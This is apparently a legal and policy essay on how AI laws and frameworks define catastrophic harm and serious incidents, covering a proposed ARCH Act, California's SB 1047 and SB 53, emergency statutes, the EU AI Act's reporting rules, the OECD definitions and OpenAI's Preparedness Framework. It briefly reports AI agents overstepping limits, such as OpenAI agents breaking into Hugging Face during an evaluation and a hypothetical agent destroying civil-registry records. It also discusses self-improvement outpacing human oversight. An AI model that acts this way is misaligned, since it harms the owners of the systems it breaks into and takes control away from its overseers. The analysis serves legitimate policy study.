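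Incident A, the delay in wages and benefits for 4 million people, has a good chance of qualifying. Payment systems are plausibly critical infrastructure, and the case would depend on whether a three-day disruption is significant. Unlike the EU AI Act, the bill does not require the disruption to be irreversible, so it does not matter that every payment eventually arrived. Incident B is less likely to qualify. Losing a whole civil registry might well debilitate a state, but a court would have to decide whether the agent disrupted the registry or only damaged part of it when it destroyed 300,000 records. The hiring model in Incident C disrupts no infrastructure, so it still falls outside the definition.

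### Who could sue over a disruption

Under the ARCH Act, a state's Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to $5 million per violation. The bill lifts that cap only for disruption of critical infrastructure, the one kind of catastrophic harm it defines without a numerical threshold. The penalty would therefore be unlimited if a model caused a significant power cut that killed nobody, but capped if it helped someone poison 1,000 people. In practice, a mass poisoning might overwhelm hospitals, and the Attorney General could then treat it as an infrastructure case too.

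One argument for lifting the cap is that a company with billions in revenue might treat $5 million as a cost of doing business. Another is that the harm from a blackout is hard to measure in deaths or damaged property. Neither explains why the cap should still apply to mass deaths. The bill also does not define what counts as one violation. Its liability section makes developers pay for harm without forbidding any particular act, so a blackout could be one violation or one for each household. Without a cap, the main limit on the penalty would be the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

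The bill lets "any person suffering catastrophic harm" sue, alone or as part of a class action. No individual suffers 100 deaths, so the phrase must mean anyone who suffers part of the harm. When people have died, their families are the obvious claimants. But an infrastructure disruption affects almost everyone a little, and the bill does not say which losses would entitle someone to sue.

Suppose a model's error cuts off a city's electricity for three days. The power company's transformers are ruined and a restaurant has to throw away its food, so both have suffered property damage. A hotel that loses bookings and a cleaner who loses three days' pay have lost only money, which lawyers call pure economic loss. American courts usually refuse to compensate strangers for this kind of loss in negligence cases, partly because the claims might never end. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied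 that rule to businesses that lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents from their homes.

Courts have sometimes restricted liability for blackouts even more tightly. During New York City's 1977 blackout, a 77-year-old tenant fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the state's highest court rejected his claim against the electricity company, Consolidated Edison, even though it had been grossly negligent. The landlord, not the tenant, had the contract for power in the common areas, and the court wanted to keep the company's liability manageable.

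It is unclear whether the ARCH Act changes these rules. The hotel would argue that it does, because the bill covers "all catastrophic harm" and its infrastructure provision would achieve little if it excluded lost income, the main effect of a disruption. The developer would answer that the bill declares frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity "within the meaning of the common law", and that the common-law doctrine concerns physical harm. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) quotes the standard legal test, which requires "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm". The hotel has the better argument, since a specific list in a statute should outweigh a general reference to the common law. A legislature could settle the question by adding a sentence on lost income to the bill.

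If each of the 4 million people in Incident A lost $40 in late fees, the developer would owe $160 million, provided the court found the delay significant and allowed claims for pure economic loss. If the court decided either point the other way, the developer would owe nothing for those fees under the Act.

The developer might also pay for someone else's carelessness. The ARCH Act exempts businesses that only use a frontier model, so a power company that ignored the developer's warnings would owe nothing under the bill, though other laws would still apply. The power company could also be a claimant. The bill lets a developer recover part of the cost from other developers of the model, but it has no rule that reduces damages when the claimant was at fault.

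Supporters of strict liability have good reasons to drop the question of fault. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make frontier AI reliably safe, so developers need a reason to invent better precautions, not just follow the ones a statute lists. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, applies the case for strict liability to infrastructure, arguing that advanced AI creates a risk to digital systems that no one can fully remove.

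These arguments support strict liability, but they would still hold if "significant disruption" were defined. Victims would no longer have to prove that a developer was careless, but they would have to prove that a disruption was significant, and a developer facing $160 million in claims would contest that just as hard. The infrastructure test would also miss part of what worries Porcaro, because an intruder who copies data and leaves the service running has not obviously disrupted anything. He was writing after an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face, where the reported loss was a set of answers to a hacking test.

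In Congress, Representative Trahan has since proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

### SB 1047's catch-all clause

California's vetoed SB 1047 used infrastructure differently. It also ended its list of harms with a catch-all clause, a final item for anything else of similar gravity. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "critical harm" as any of the following, if an AI model caused or materially enabled it:

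- Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
- Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it.
- "Other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity" to those above.

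The second item requires an attack on infrastructure but doesn't measure harm by the disruption that follows. A cyberattack that closed a port for a week and did $300 million of damage would fall short of the $500 million threshold, whereas under the ARCH Act the closure alone could be enough. But SB 1047 counted "damage" of any kind, so lost business might have counted toward the threshold.

The catch-all covered only grave harms to public safety and security that were about as severe as the other listed harms. Courts also tend to read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the specific items before them. The hiring model in Incident C would almost certainly not qualify, and the late payments in Incident A probably would not either. A software fault that disabled a state's emergency phone line for several days would be a better candidate because it would endanger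 public safety, although it would involve no weapon, attack or crime.

The clause still left developers unsure how severe a harm had to be to count as comparable. The bill gave an exact sum of $500 million but did not define "mass casualties". It is also not obvious how to compare that sum with the harm from a disabled phone line that delayed thousands of ambulances without provably killing anyone.

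Legislators had already tightened the wording. In April 2024, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the clause covered other "comparably severe threats to public safety and security". By June it required grave harms instead of threats, and it kept that form through to the final text.

Some critics objected to the clause itself. Techdirt's *SB 1047* criticized a "broad catch-all provision" in an earlier version of the bill. In a discussion of *Guide to SB 1047*, an explainer by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, one participant feared that California's Supreme Court would read the bill in whatever way was politically convenient. Another was confident that the court would apply the text as written, and offered to bet on it. The first participant's fear could come true without judges ignoring the text, because they could honestly interpret a phrase like "other grave harms" in several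 ways.

Most of the organized opposition to SB 1047 focused on parts of the bill other than the catch-all for harms of comparable severity. In *Vote “No” on SB 1047* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce complained that critical harms included "not only weapons of mass destruction, but also automated phishing campaigns". But a phishing campaign that stole $500 million would more naturally fall under the item on crimes, so deleting the catch-all would not have met the objection. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that vague laws may be unconstitutional and that uncertainty would deter developers until courts had settled the bill's meaning. Its examples of vague terms included "artificial intelligence" and "reasonable assurance".

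Defenders tended to describe the bill as though the catch-all added little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) said the bill would prohibit using models only in "extreme cases involving unreasonable risks of mass casualties or massive economic damages". If the catch-all did no more than that, the bill hardly needed it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) defended the bill against misreadings of its rules on perjury, shutdowns and which developers it covered.

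SB 1047 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so they had to judge the risk in advance. The most practical objection, raised by House Science Committee Democrats, was that no standardized evaluations yet existed for deciding whether a system could cause such harm. The catch-all for "other grave harms" makes this problem worse, because a developer can test whether a model helps with nerve agents but cannot design a test for harms that no one has specified.

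If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and a court order against the developer.

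SB 53 dropped the catch-all for harms of comparable severity, removed critical infrastructure from the definition, and replaced "mass casualties" with a figure. It also made the legal consequences much lighter. A catch-all would therefore have done less harm in SB 53 than in SB 1047, because misjudging its scope would have affected what a developer wrote in its framework, not whether it could release a model.

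### Function criteria in emergency law

The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would also have created a state office to describe which AI events were likely to amount to a state of emergency. Emergency laws already measure severity by whether services and institutions still work, and officials have used them for two decades.

In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, the U.S. Congress defined a "catastrophic incident". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) for national emergency management (6 U.S.C. 701) describes it as a natural or man-made disaster with "extraordinary levels of casualties or damage or disruption" that severely affects the population, infrastructure, environment, economy, national morale or government functions in an area. Because disruption is enough without casualties, Incident B could qualify if losing the records stopped a region's officials from issuing passports or settling estates,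 though it is debatable whether a software failure is a "disaster".

The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which has to prepare for such incidents, is the main user of this definition. For example, the statute defines "surge capacity" as the ability to increase rescue, food, shelter and medical care quickly during such an incident. If the agency reads "extraordinary" too broadly, it may store more supplies than it needs. Nobody has to pay damages as a result, and federal disaster aid mostly depends on separate declarations by the President.

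Congress reused the definition in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. That version, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, adds duration by saying that a catastrophic incident may have "a sustained national impact over a prolonged period of time". It uses the federal definition of critical infrastructure and lists threats from emerging technologies alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The consequence is again light, since the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the emergency agency must only assess these risks and report to Congress every ten years.

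The UK's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* is more specific about services. Its definition of an emergency includes an event that threatens "serious damage to human welfare". The event must involve, or be capable of causing, something on a fixed list. Besides death, injury, homelessness and property damage, the list includes "disruption of a supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel" and disruption of communications, transport or health services. Incident A fits easily, because delayed wages and benefits disrupt a supply of money. Incident B fits only as damage to property, because the list does not include government records or public functions.

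The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* confirm that the list of supplies and services is exhaustive, with no catch-all. Ministers can add or remove an item by order, which for the UK government requires the approval of both Houses of Parliament. This process is slower to cover unforeseen harms than SB 1047's clause would have been, but everyone can read a new item before it applies to them.

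Ready Scotland's *Definition of emergency*, official guidance for Scottish responders, notes that the Act does not define "serious damage" beyond this list. But the Act does require police forces, fire services, councils and other main responders to plan for an emergency if it would seriously obstruct their work, or if they would probably need to act and could not do so without moving or adding resources. A fire service can judge this from its own staffing and equipment, without deciding what "serious" means in the abstract.

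Disruption to the same listed services can also allow the government to make temporary regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament, a much heavier consequence. The emergency must affect the country or at least a region. As well as defining an emergency, UK law requires the regulations to be necessary, urgent and proportionate, and they lapse within days unless Parliament approves them. The government did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it relied on other legislation.

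A state adapting the ARCH Act could borrow the British approach by listing services such as electricity, water and emergency calls, and letting its legislature add others later. Developers would then know which services counted, but a court would still have to decide how long an outage must last before anyone could claim damages.

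## The EU AI Act's serious incidents: irreversible disruption and widespread infringement

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to report a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is both serious and irreversible, so how long an outage lasts may not matter. If a faulty AI system cut off a region's electricity for three weeks and engineers then fully restored it, the disruption would be serious but might not have to be reported, because it was reversed.

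This requirement is part of the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which applies mainly to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for hiring, credit scoring, policing and running utilities, as well as AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The provider (the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name) must report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority, a regulator that can order unsafe products off the market.

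### The four limbs and their deadlines

Under Article 3(49), an AI system's failure counts as a serious incident if it directly or indirectly causes at least one of four results. Article 73 sets the reporting deadlines. The third column below draws on the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which explains how the Commission interprets the definition.

| Limb | Result | Must the harm be permanent? | Latest report |
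|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Death of a person | Death always is | 10 days |
| (a) | Serious harm to a person's health | No, a temporary impairment can count | 15 days |
| (b) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| (c) | Breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | No | 15 days, or 2 if the breach is "widespread" |
| (d) | Serious harm to property or the environment | No, but permanence is a factor | 15 days |

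The time limits run from when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident. They are maximums, and the provider must report immediately once it establishes that its system caused, or probably caused, the harm.

A single death is enough for a serious incident under the EU AI Act, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The laws have different purposes. The European Commission describes serious incident reports as an early warning system that helps authorities spot harmful patterns, and authorities need to know about the first death to do this.

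The three-week blackout could therefore still count under another limb. If a patient died because the loss of power stopped their ventilator, the provider would have to report the death within 10 days. If a surge ruined a factory's machines, that could be serious harm to property. The draft accepts indirect causes like these if the harm would probably not have happened without the malfunction. Limb (b) leaves out a blackout whose only harm is disruption, such as closed shops, lost wages and cold homes.

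After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it and correct the problem, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover. Article 73 does not entitle victims to compensation.

### Which disruptions are serious and irreversible

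The Act does not explain when a disruption is serious or what makes it irreversible. The Commission's draft guidance, published on 26 September 2025, gives three signs that a disruption is serious. It might threaten life or physical safety, including by seriously harming basic supplies or the core functions of the state. It might destroy key infrastructure. Or it might cause "Disruption in social and economic activities", which is broad enough to cover short disruptions such as a morning of cancelled trains.

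Because seriousness excludes so little, most of the filtering depends on irreversibility. The draft asks authorities and companies to consider whether the disruption:

- requires someone to rebuild physical infrastructure, or destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available;
- contaminates water, soil or air;
- destroys or corrupts essential records, such as patient data, civil registries or financial transactions, that nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct;
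- permanently disables a critical node, such as a rail junction or power substation, that would take years to repair or replace;
- destroys a satellite that would typically take years to replace.

Several of these harms are eventually reversible, since a utility can build a new substation and an operator can launch another satellite. The draft therefore treats "irreversible" as closer to "very slow or difficult to reverse". This reading is sensible because engineers can rebuild almost any infrastructure with enough time and money, so limb (b) would cover almost nothing if read literally. But it makes permanence a matter of degree, and the draft sets no minimum period. A transformer that takes eight months to replace is probably "not readily available", depending on how one reads "readily". The draft does not mention time for contamination, so smoke that clears by the evening might qualify.

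The draft also moves the focus from the disruption to the damage. Suppose a malfunction destroys a substation that will take three years to replace, but the grid operator reroutes the power within a minute and customers barely notice. Under the draft's tests, this would probably be a serious and irreversible incident, because the malfunction destroyed key infrastructure and disabled a node for years. The three-week, region-wide blackout would not meet the same tests if it broke nothing that was hard to replace. The provider in the substation case could fairly object that the Act requires an irreversible disruption and this one was over within a minute.

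Incident B, in which an AI agent destroys 300,000 civil-registry records and their backups, fits the test for records well, at least for entries that clerks cannot rebuild from other papers. The draft does not specify how many lost entries would be enough. The registry would also have to be critical infrastructure, which the Act defines by reference to an earlier directive as something "necessary for the provision of an essential service". Even then, Article 73 would apply only if the agent was a high-risk system, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not clearly include maintaining public records.

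Incident A, the three-day delay in paying 4 million people, almost certainly does not count as an irreversible disruption. It disrupted social and economic activity on a large scale, but every payment eventually arrived.

### The exception for infrastructure operators

Limb (b) might require few reports even when infrastructure suffers permanent damage. Two other EU laws, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, already require operators of essential services to report major disruptions, reversible or not, and to give a first warning within 24 hours. To avoid duplicate reports, the AI Act requires certain providers that already have equivalent reporting duties to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

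The draft applies this exception to all the high-risk systems the Act lists for digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. If a grid-control system destroyed a substation, its provider would not have to report the incident under the AI Act unless the failure also breached someone's fundamental rights. One of the draft's examples of such a breach is a system that decides where to cut power during a shortage and systematically chooses low-income areas.

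The draft's reading of the exception is wider than the Act's wording, which depends on the provider's own duties. A software company that sells a control system to a grid operator may have no duty to report blackouts. The operator would still report the blackout under the other laws, but possibly to a different authority, and the operator may know little about why the software failed. An earlier passage in the draft is inconsistent with this reading. It tells a provider to treat a severe disruption reported by its customer as a serious incident under the AI Act if the provider's system caused the disruption and the damage is irreversible. The final guidance can keep only one of these positions, and the earlier one would be more useful to a regulator trying to learn how AI systems fail.

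### When permanence is still unknown

Two days is often too short to find out whether a harm is permanent. If an AI system corrupts a hospital network's patient records, engineers might need a week to discover whether an old backup is usable. Under the draft, a provider who does not yet know should submit an initial report. The Act allows this report to be incomplete, and the provider can supply the rest later.

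For the first two days, the draft effectively replaces "irreversible" with "possibly irreversible". Authorities will receive some reports about disruptions that end harmlessly, but filing such a report takes the company little effort, and it can correct the report later. The same approach would work badly for a more serious consequence such as damages, because a court could not order a company to pay for permanently lost data and then take the money back when someone found a backup.

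The draft's solution has a weak legal basis, however. Under the Act, a provider "may" submit an incomplete report, and it has a duty to report only if there is a serious incident. If a provider says nothing and the backup turns out to work, the disruption wasn't irreversible and so wasn't a serious incident under limb (b). It's hard to see what rule the provider broke. If the records are permanently lost, the provider could argue that it became aware of a serious incident only when the last attempt at recovery failed. A provider could therefore delay reporting in the hope that recovery succeeds. The legislature could remove that incentive by amending Article 73 so that a reasonable possibility of permanent disruption is enough to start the two-day reporting period.

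Other parts of the draft avoid the problem by treating permanence as one factor among several. To decide whether harm to property is serious, a provider should consider whether the property can be restored, its cultural significance, the effect on livelihoods and the cost of repair. The damage should stop the property from serving its purpose and exceed 5% of its purchase price. For the environment, the draft borrows factors from a directive on environmental crime, including how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible. A provider can apply these tests without being certain that the harm is permanent, though two providers could weigh the same factors differently.

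### A breadth criterion that counts countries

The Act's breadth criterion counts Member States instead of people. Under Article 3(61), a breach of EU law that protects individuals is a "widespread infringement" if it meets either of two conditions:

- It harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in at least two Member States other than the one where the breach took place or the company responsible is based.
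- The same operator commits it at the same time in at least three Member States, with common features such as the same unlawful practice, and it harms or is likely to harm collective interests.

The number of victims does not determine whether an infringement is widespread. If a German company's credit-scoring tool discriminated against 5 million people, all in Germany, the infringement would not be widespread, but if it discriminated against 30 people, ten each in Malta, Cyprus and Luxembourg, it could be. The draft's only requirement about the number of people is that the interest belong to a group rather than one individual. Its examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions.

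The definition of "widespread infringement" closely follows a 2017 EU regulation on cooperation between consumer-protection authorities. Counting countries makes sense there, because the count determines when national authorities have to work together. The 2017 regulation also has a higher category for infringements that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of Member States that together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. The AI Act did not adopt that category, so it has no measure of breadth that depends on population.

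Counting countries is practical because a provider usually knows where its customers are. The provider can often apply the test within two days, without having to estimate how many people its system affected or decide what "affected" means.

According to the draft, a provider has to report a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident. Reaching a third member state therefore shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 2, but does not by itself make an event reportable.

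### Fundamental rights "on a large scale"

The European Commission's draft guidance adds a second breadth criterion, which the Act does not contain. Limbs (a), (b) and (d) of the Act's definition of a serious incident all use the word "serious", but limb (c) covers any breach of EU-law obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". Under the draft, providers would report only those breaches that "significantly interfere", "on a large scale", with rights protected by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

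The Commission has a good practical reason to limit which breaches providers must report, because otherwise authorities would struggle to find the important ones. The Charter protects personal data, so a late answer to someone who asks a company for a copy of their data could count as a breach of an obligation that protects a fundamental right. The Commission also argues in its draft that Article 73 concerns only serious incidents, and that every limb of the definition must therefore have some threshold of seriousness.

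That argument is somewhat circular, because limb (c) is part of the definition of "serious incident". The legislature wrote "serious" into the other three limbs and left it out of this one, which suggests that it regarded any such breach as serious enough. Even if limb (c) needs a threshold, a breach can be serious without affecting many people. Suppose a face-recognition system wrongly matches one man to a crime and he spends four months in jail. The interference with his liberty is severe and cannot be undone, but one man is not "a large scale". The draft requires both significance and scale, so the provider would not have to report it under this limb. If the draft said "or" instead of "and", the provider would have to report the wrongful imprisonment but still not the late data requests.

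The draft gives no number for "large scale". Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region or addresses in certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. All three involve a pattern in how a system treats a group, which suggests that a systematic fault might be enough even if few people have encountered it so far. But a recruitment tool that rejected six women at one small firm would fit the first example and still not seem large in scale. The draft also mentions one person losing a loan because of a wrong credit assessment, but only to illustrate indirect causation. Under the draft's later test, the provider would not have to report that case.

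Incident C, the hiring model that wrongly screened out 2 million people over two years, could qualify. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the Act, 2 million people is a large scale, and the draft treats misclassification as a possible incident or malfunction. The Act also has no single-incident rule like California's to exclude harm that accumulates. If the model rejected people because of their gender or ethnicity, the case would match the draft's example, and if it did so in three Member States at once, the provider would have two days to report it. If the model was simply bad at judging ability and its errors fell evenly on everyone, it might have breached no obligation that protects fundamental rights, and the provider might have nothing to report even though 2 million people would have lost the same opportunities.

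### The OECD's definitions

The Act's definition closely resembles those in the OECD's 2024 paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. The OECD based its wording partly on the draft AI Act, and the Commission now tries to align its guidance with the OECD's framework. But the OECD's definitions have no legal effect of their own, and they differ from the Act's on permanence and breadth.

The OECD distinguishes an "AI incident" from a "serious AI incident". Any disruption of critical infrastructure can be an incident, but it is a serious one only if the disruption is "serious and irreversible". The repaired blackout would therefore count as at least an ordinary incident under the OECD's definitions, whereas the AI Act does not require ordinary incidents to be reported. The OECD also counts serious harm to "communities" as a serious incident, which would arguably include three weeks without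 electricity even if power were fully restored. The AI Act's equivalent provision covers only harm to property and the environment.

On fundamental rights, the OECD's text is closer to the Commission's draft than the Act is. It requires a "serious" violation of human rights or a "serious" breach of the relevant law, but not a large-scale one, so the case of the man who spent four months in jail could qualify.

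The OECD's highest category is an "AI disaster", a serious AI incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources. The effects can be immediate and local, or widespread and long-lasting. Whether an event qualifies depends partly on local capacity, much as it does under the British rule based on whether a fire service would need extra resources. The same water system failure could be a disaster on a small island but manageable in Paris. A regulator would need to know how well prepared a place was before classifying the event, so a distant software company would find the category hard to apply to its own product.

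### Criticism of the draft

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of the definition for its undefined or vague terms, which make it hard to build a reporting process. The draft's examples address some of this criticism, but the terms "large scale", "readily available" and "social and economic activities" still leave room for argument. National authorities could also interpret them differently, since most providers report to the authority of the Member State where the incident occurred.

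*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents*, written for Tech Policy Press by a group that responded to the Commission's consultation, makes a different objection. It argues that the draft assumes one AI system fails once and causes one harm, when some of the most serious risks come from systems that interact and produce cumulative or cascading effects. The OECD's definition is better here because it covers a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems".

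The objection is partly right. Suppose two companies' trading agents react to each other and crash an electricity market. If neither agent would have caused the crash alone, each meets the draft's causal test, so both providers would have to report if the harm was serious enough. The test works less well when fifty agents each contribute a little and the crash would have happened without any one of them. Every provider could truthfully say that its system made no difference. Each might also see only its own agent's ordinary behaviour and never suspect it was part of an incident.

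### The Digital Omnibus and the start date

The Commission missed the Act's August 2025 deadline for issuing guidance on Article 73 and had still not published a final version in late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in listed uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

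The Omnibus did not change the definitions of a serious incident or a widespread infringement, and it did not expressly postpone the reporting duty in Article 73. Its delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in another chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus* therefore treats the duty as in force since 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, it even describes the Omnibus as bringing the duty forward.

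Providers have a strong argument that they do not have to report yet. The postponed sections include most of Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, a provider can argue that the law has not classified any system as high-risk, so the reporting duty in Article 73 does not cover any. The amended Article 111 also limits the duty, because it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. A hiring system on sale today could therefore remain outside the reporting duty in 2029 if its provider never significantly redesigned it. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

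The providers have the better argument, because Article 111 limits the whole Act, not just the postponed sections. If they are right, the two-day deadline for reporting irreversible disruption will have little practical effect before December 2027, and authorities will have no body of reports to learn from when deciding what "irreversible" means.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will normally report serious incidents to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees such models. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure. Reports about high-risk systems on the largest online platforms will also normally go to the AI Office. This could make decisions about "large scale" more consistent, because one office would see cases from all 27 Member States.

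### General-purpose models

Article 55 already imposes a separate duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with systemic risk. Since August 2025, they have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", with no fixed number of days. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI.

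The Act's definition does not quite fit this duty, because Article 3(49) refers to an incident of an AI system and Article 55 concerns models. The draft guidance for high-risk systems leaves this problem to separate Commission guidelines and to the Code of Practice that many model developers have signed. In November 2025, the Commission issued a reporting template for model providers. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company not to report.

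In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concluded that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) noted that one of the models behind the agents was unreleased. It is debatable how far the Act covers a model that is not yet on the EU market.

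OpenAI did not file a formal report about another security incident, known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv. According to Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. The AI Office already knew about RubyGems and was in contact with the company.

The four limbs help explain the uncertainty. When an AI agent breaks into a computer network, it may copy files and leave every service running. Nobody dies, no infrastructure suffers an irreversible disruption, and the owner may struggle to show serious harm to property. If the agent exposes personal data, the breach might fall under limb (c), but if the AI Office applied the Commission's large-scale test to models, a small leak would be excluded. A break-in could show that a developer had lost control of a very capable model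 and still cause none of the four results. The federal FRONTIER Act in the US would require a report of a loss of control even if nobody was harmed.

By late November, the Commission had instead asked OpenAI and Anthropic directly for more details about recent incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. These questions can cover break-ins that caused no lasting damage, but the Commission can ask about an incident only after it has some reason to suspect one. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report after such incidents.

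## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: harm that cannot be remedied

Under the EU AI Act, a company judges whether a harm is permanent after something has gone wrong, sometimes within two days. OpenAI makes a similar judgment in advance. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for testing its models for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI chooses which abilities to test for partly by whether the harm they could cause would be permanent.

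### The five conditions

OpenAI tracks an ability if it creates a risk that meets all five of these conditions:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
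- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or the harm is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

Three groups of abilities meet the conditions: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI calls these Tracked Categories and sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

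The figures for "severe" are far above California's casualty-and-dollar threshold. The dollar figure, "hundreds of billions", means at least $200 billion. But "economic damage" covers more than the property damage California counts, so it could include lost wages, and the harm need not come from a single incident. The registry deletion in Incident B would easily meet the fifth condition but fall far short of "severe".

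A risk must meet all five conditions, so permanence alone never puts an ability on the list. The harm from a nuclear explosion is immediate and irreversible, yet OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological abilities to a lower tier, the Research Categories, in April 2025. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that anyone trying to build a weapon faces large physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material.

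Permanence played a larger part in putting self-improvement on the list. OpenAI calls the risk "potentially irremediable" because AI research could speed up so much that the company's oversight falls behind and people lose control of the system. A model can meet the Critical threshold by letting OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. Faster research doesn't injure anyone by itself, so the case for tracking it depends on what people could no longer correct. The word "potentially" also sets a looser standard than the condition itself, which requires the harm to be inevitable.

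### Persuasion leaves the list

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes its Critical threshold, which described content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief that goes against their own interests. The April 2025 version dropped the category. OpenAI said it would handle these risks through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

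OpenAI said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which condition they failed, but the same sentence refers to its definition of severe harm, which suggests that the problem was the size of the harm, not its permanence. Persuasion would also be hard to fit under the fifth condition, because a campaign that slowly convinces people of something false does its damage over months, and other people can in principle correct the falsehood.

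Mowshowitz accepted that many persuasion risks need a response from society as a whole, but argued that this does not excuse OpenAI from preparing for them. His objection is strongest against OpenAI's decision to leave persuasion out of its Research Categories as well. OpenAI created those categories for abilities that do not meet all five conditions but could still contribute to severe harm, so failing a condition does not explain why persuasion was left out.

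### The version in force in late 2026

OpenAI was apparently still using the April 2025 version in November 2026, although it has promised to revise it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Its reasons were the July break-in at Hugging Face and signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, would reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

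Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that rating, the company's first Critical rating for any model. It applied almost word for word the threshold from April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, assesses the same three Tracked Categories. It rates both new models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and GPT-6.2 Astra also High for self-improvement, according to the ratings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

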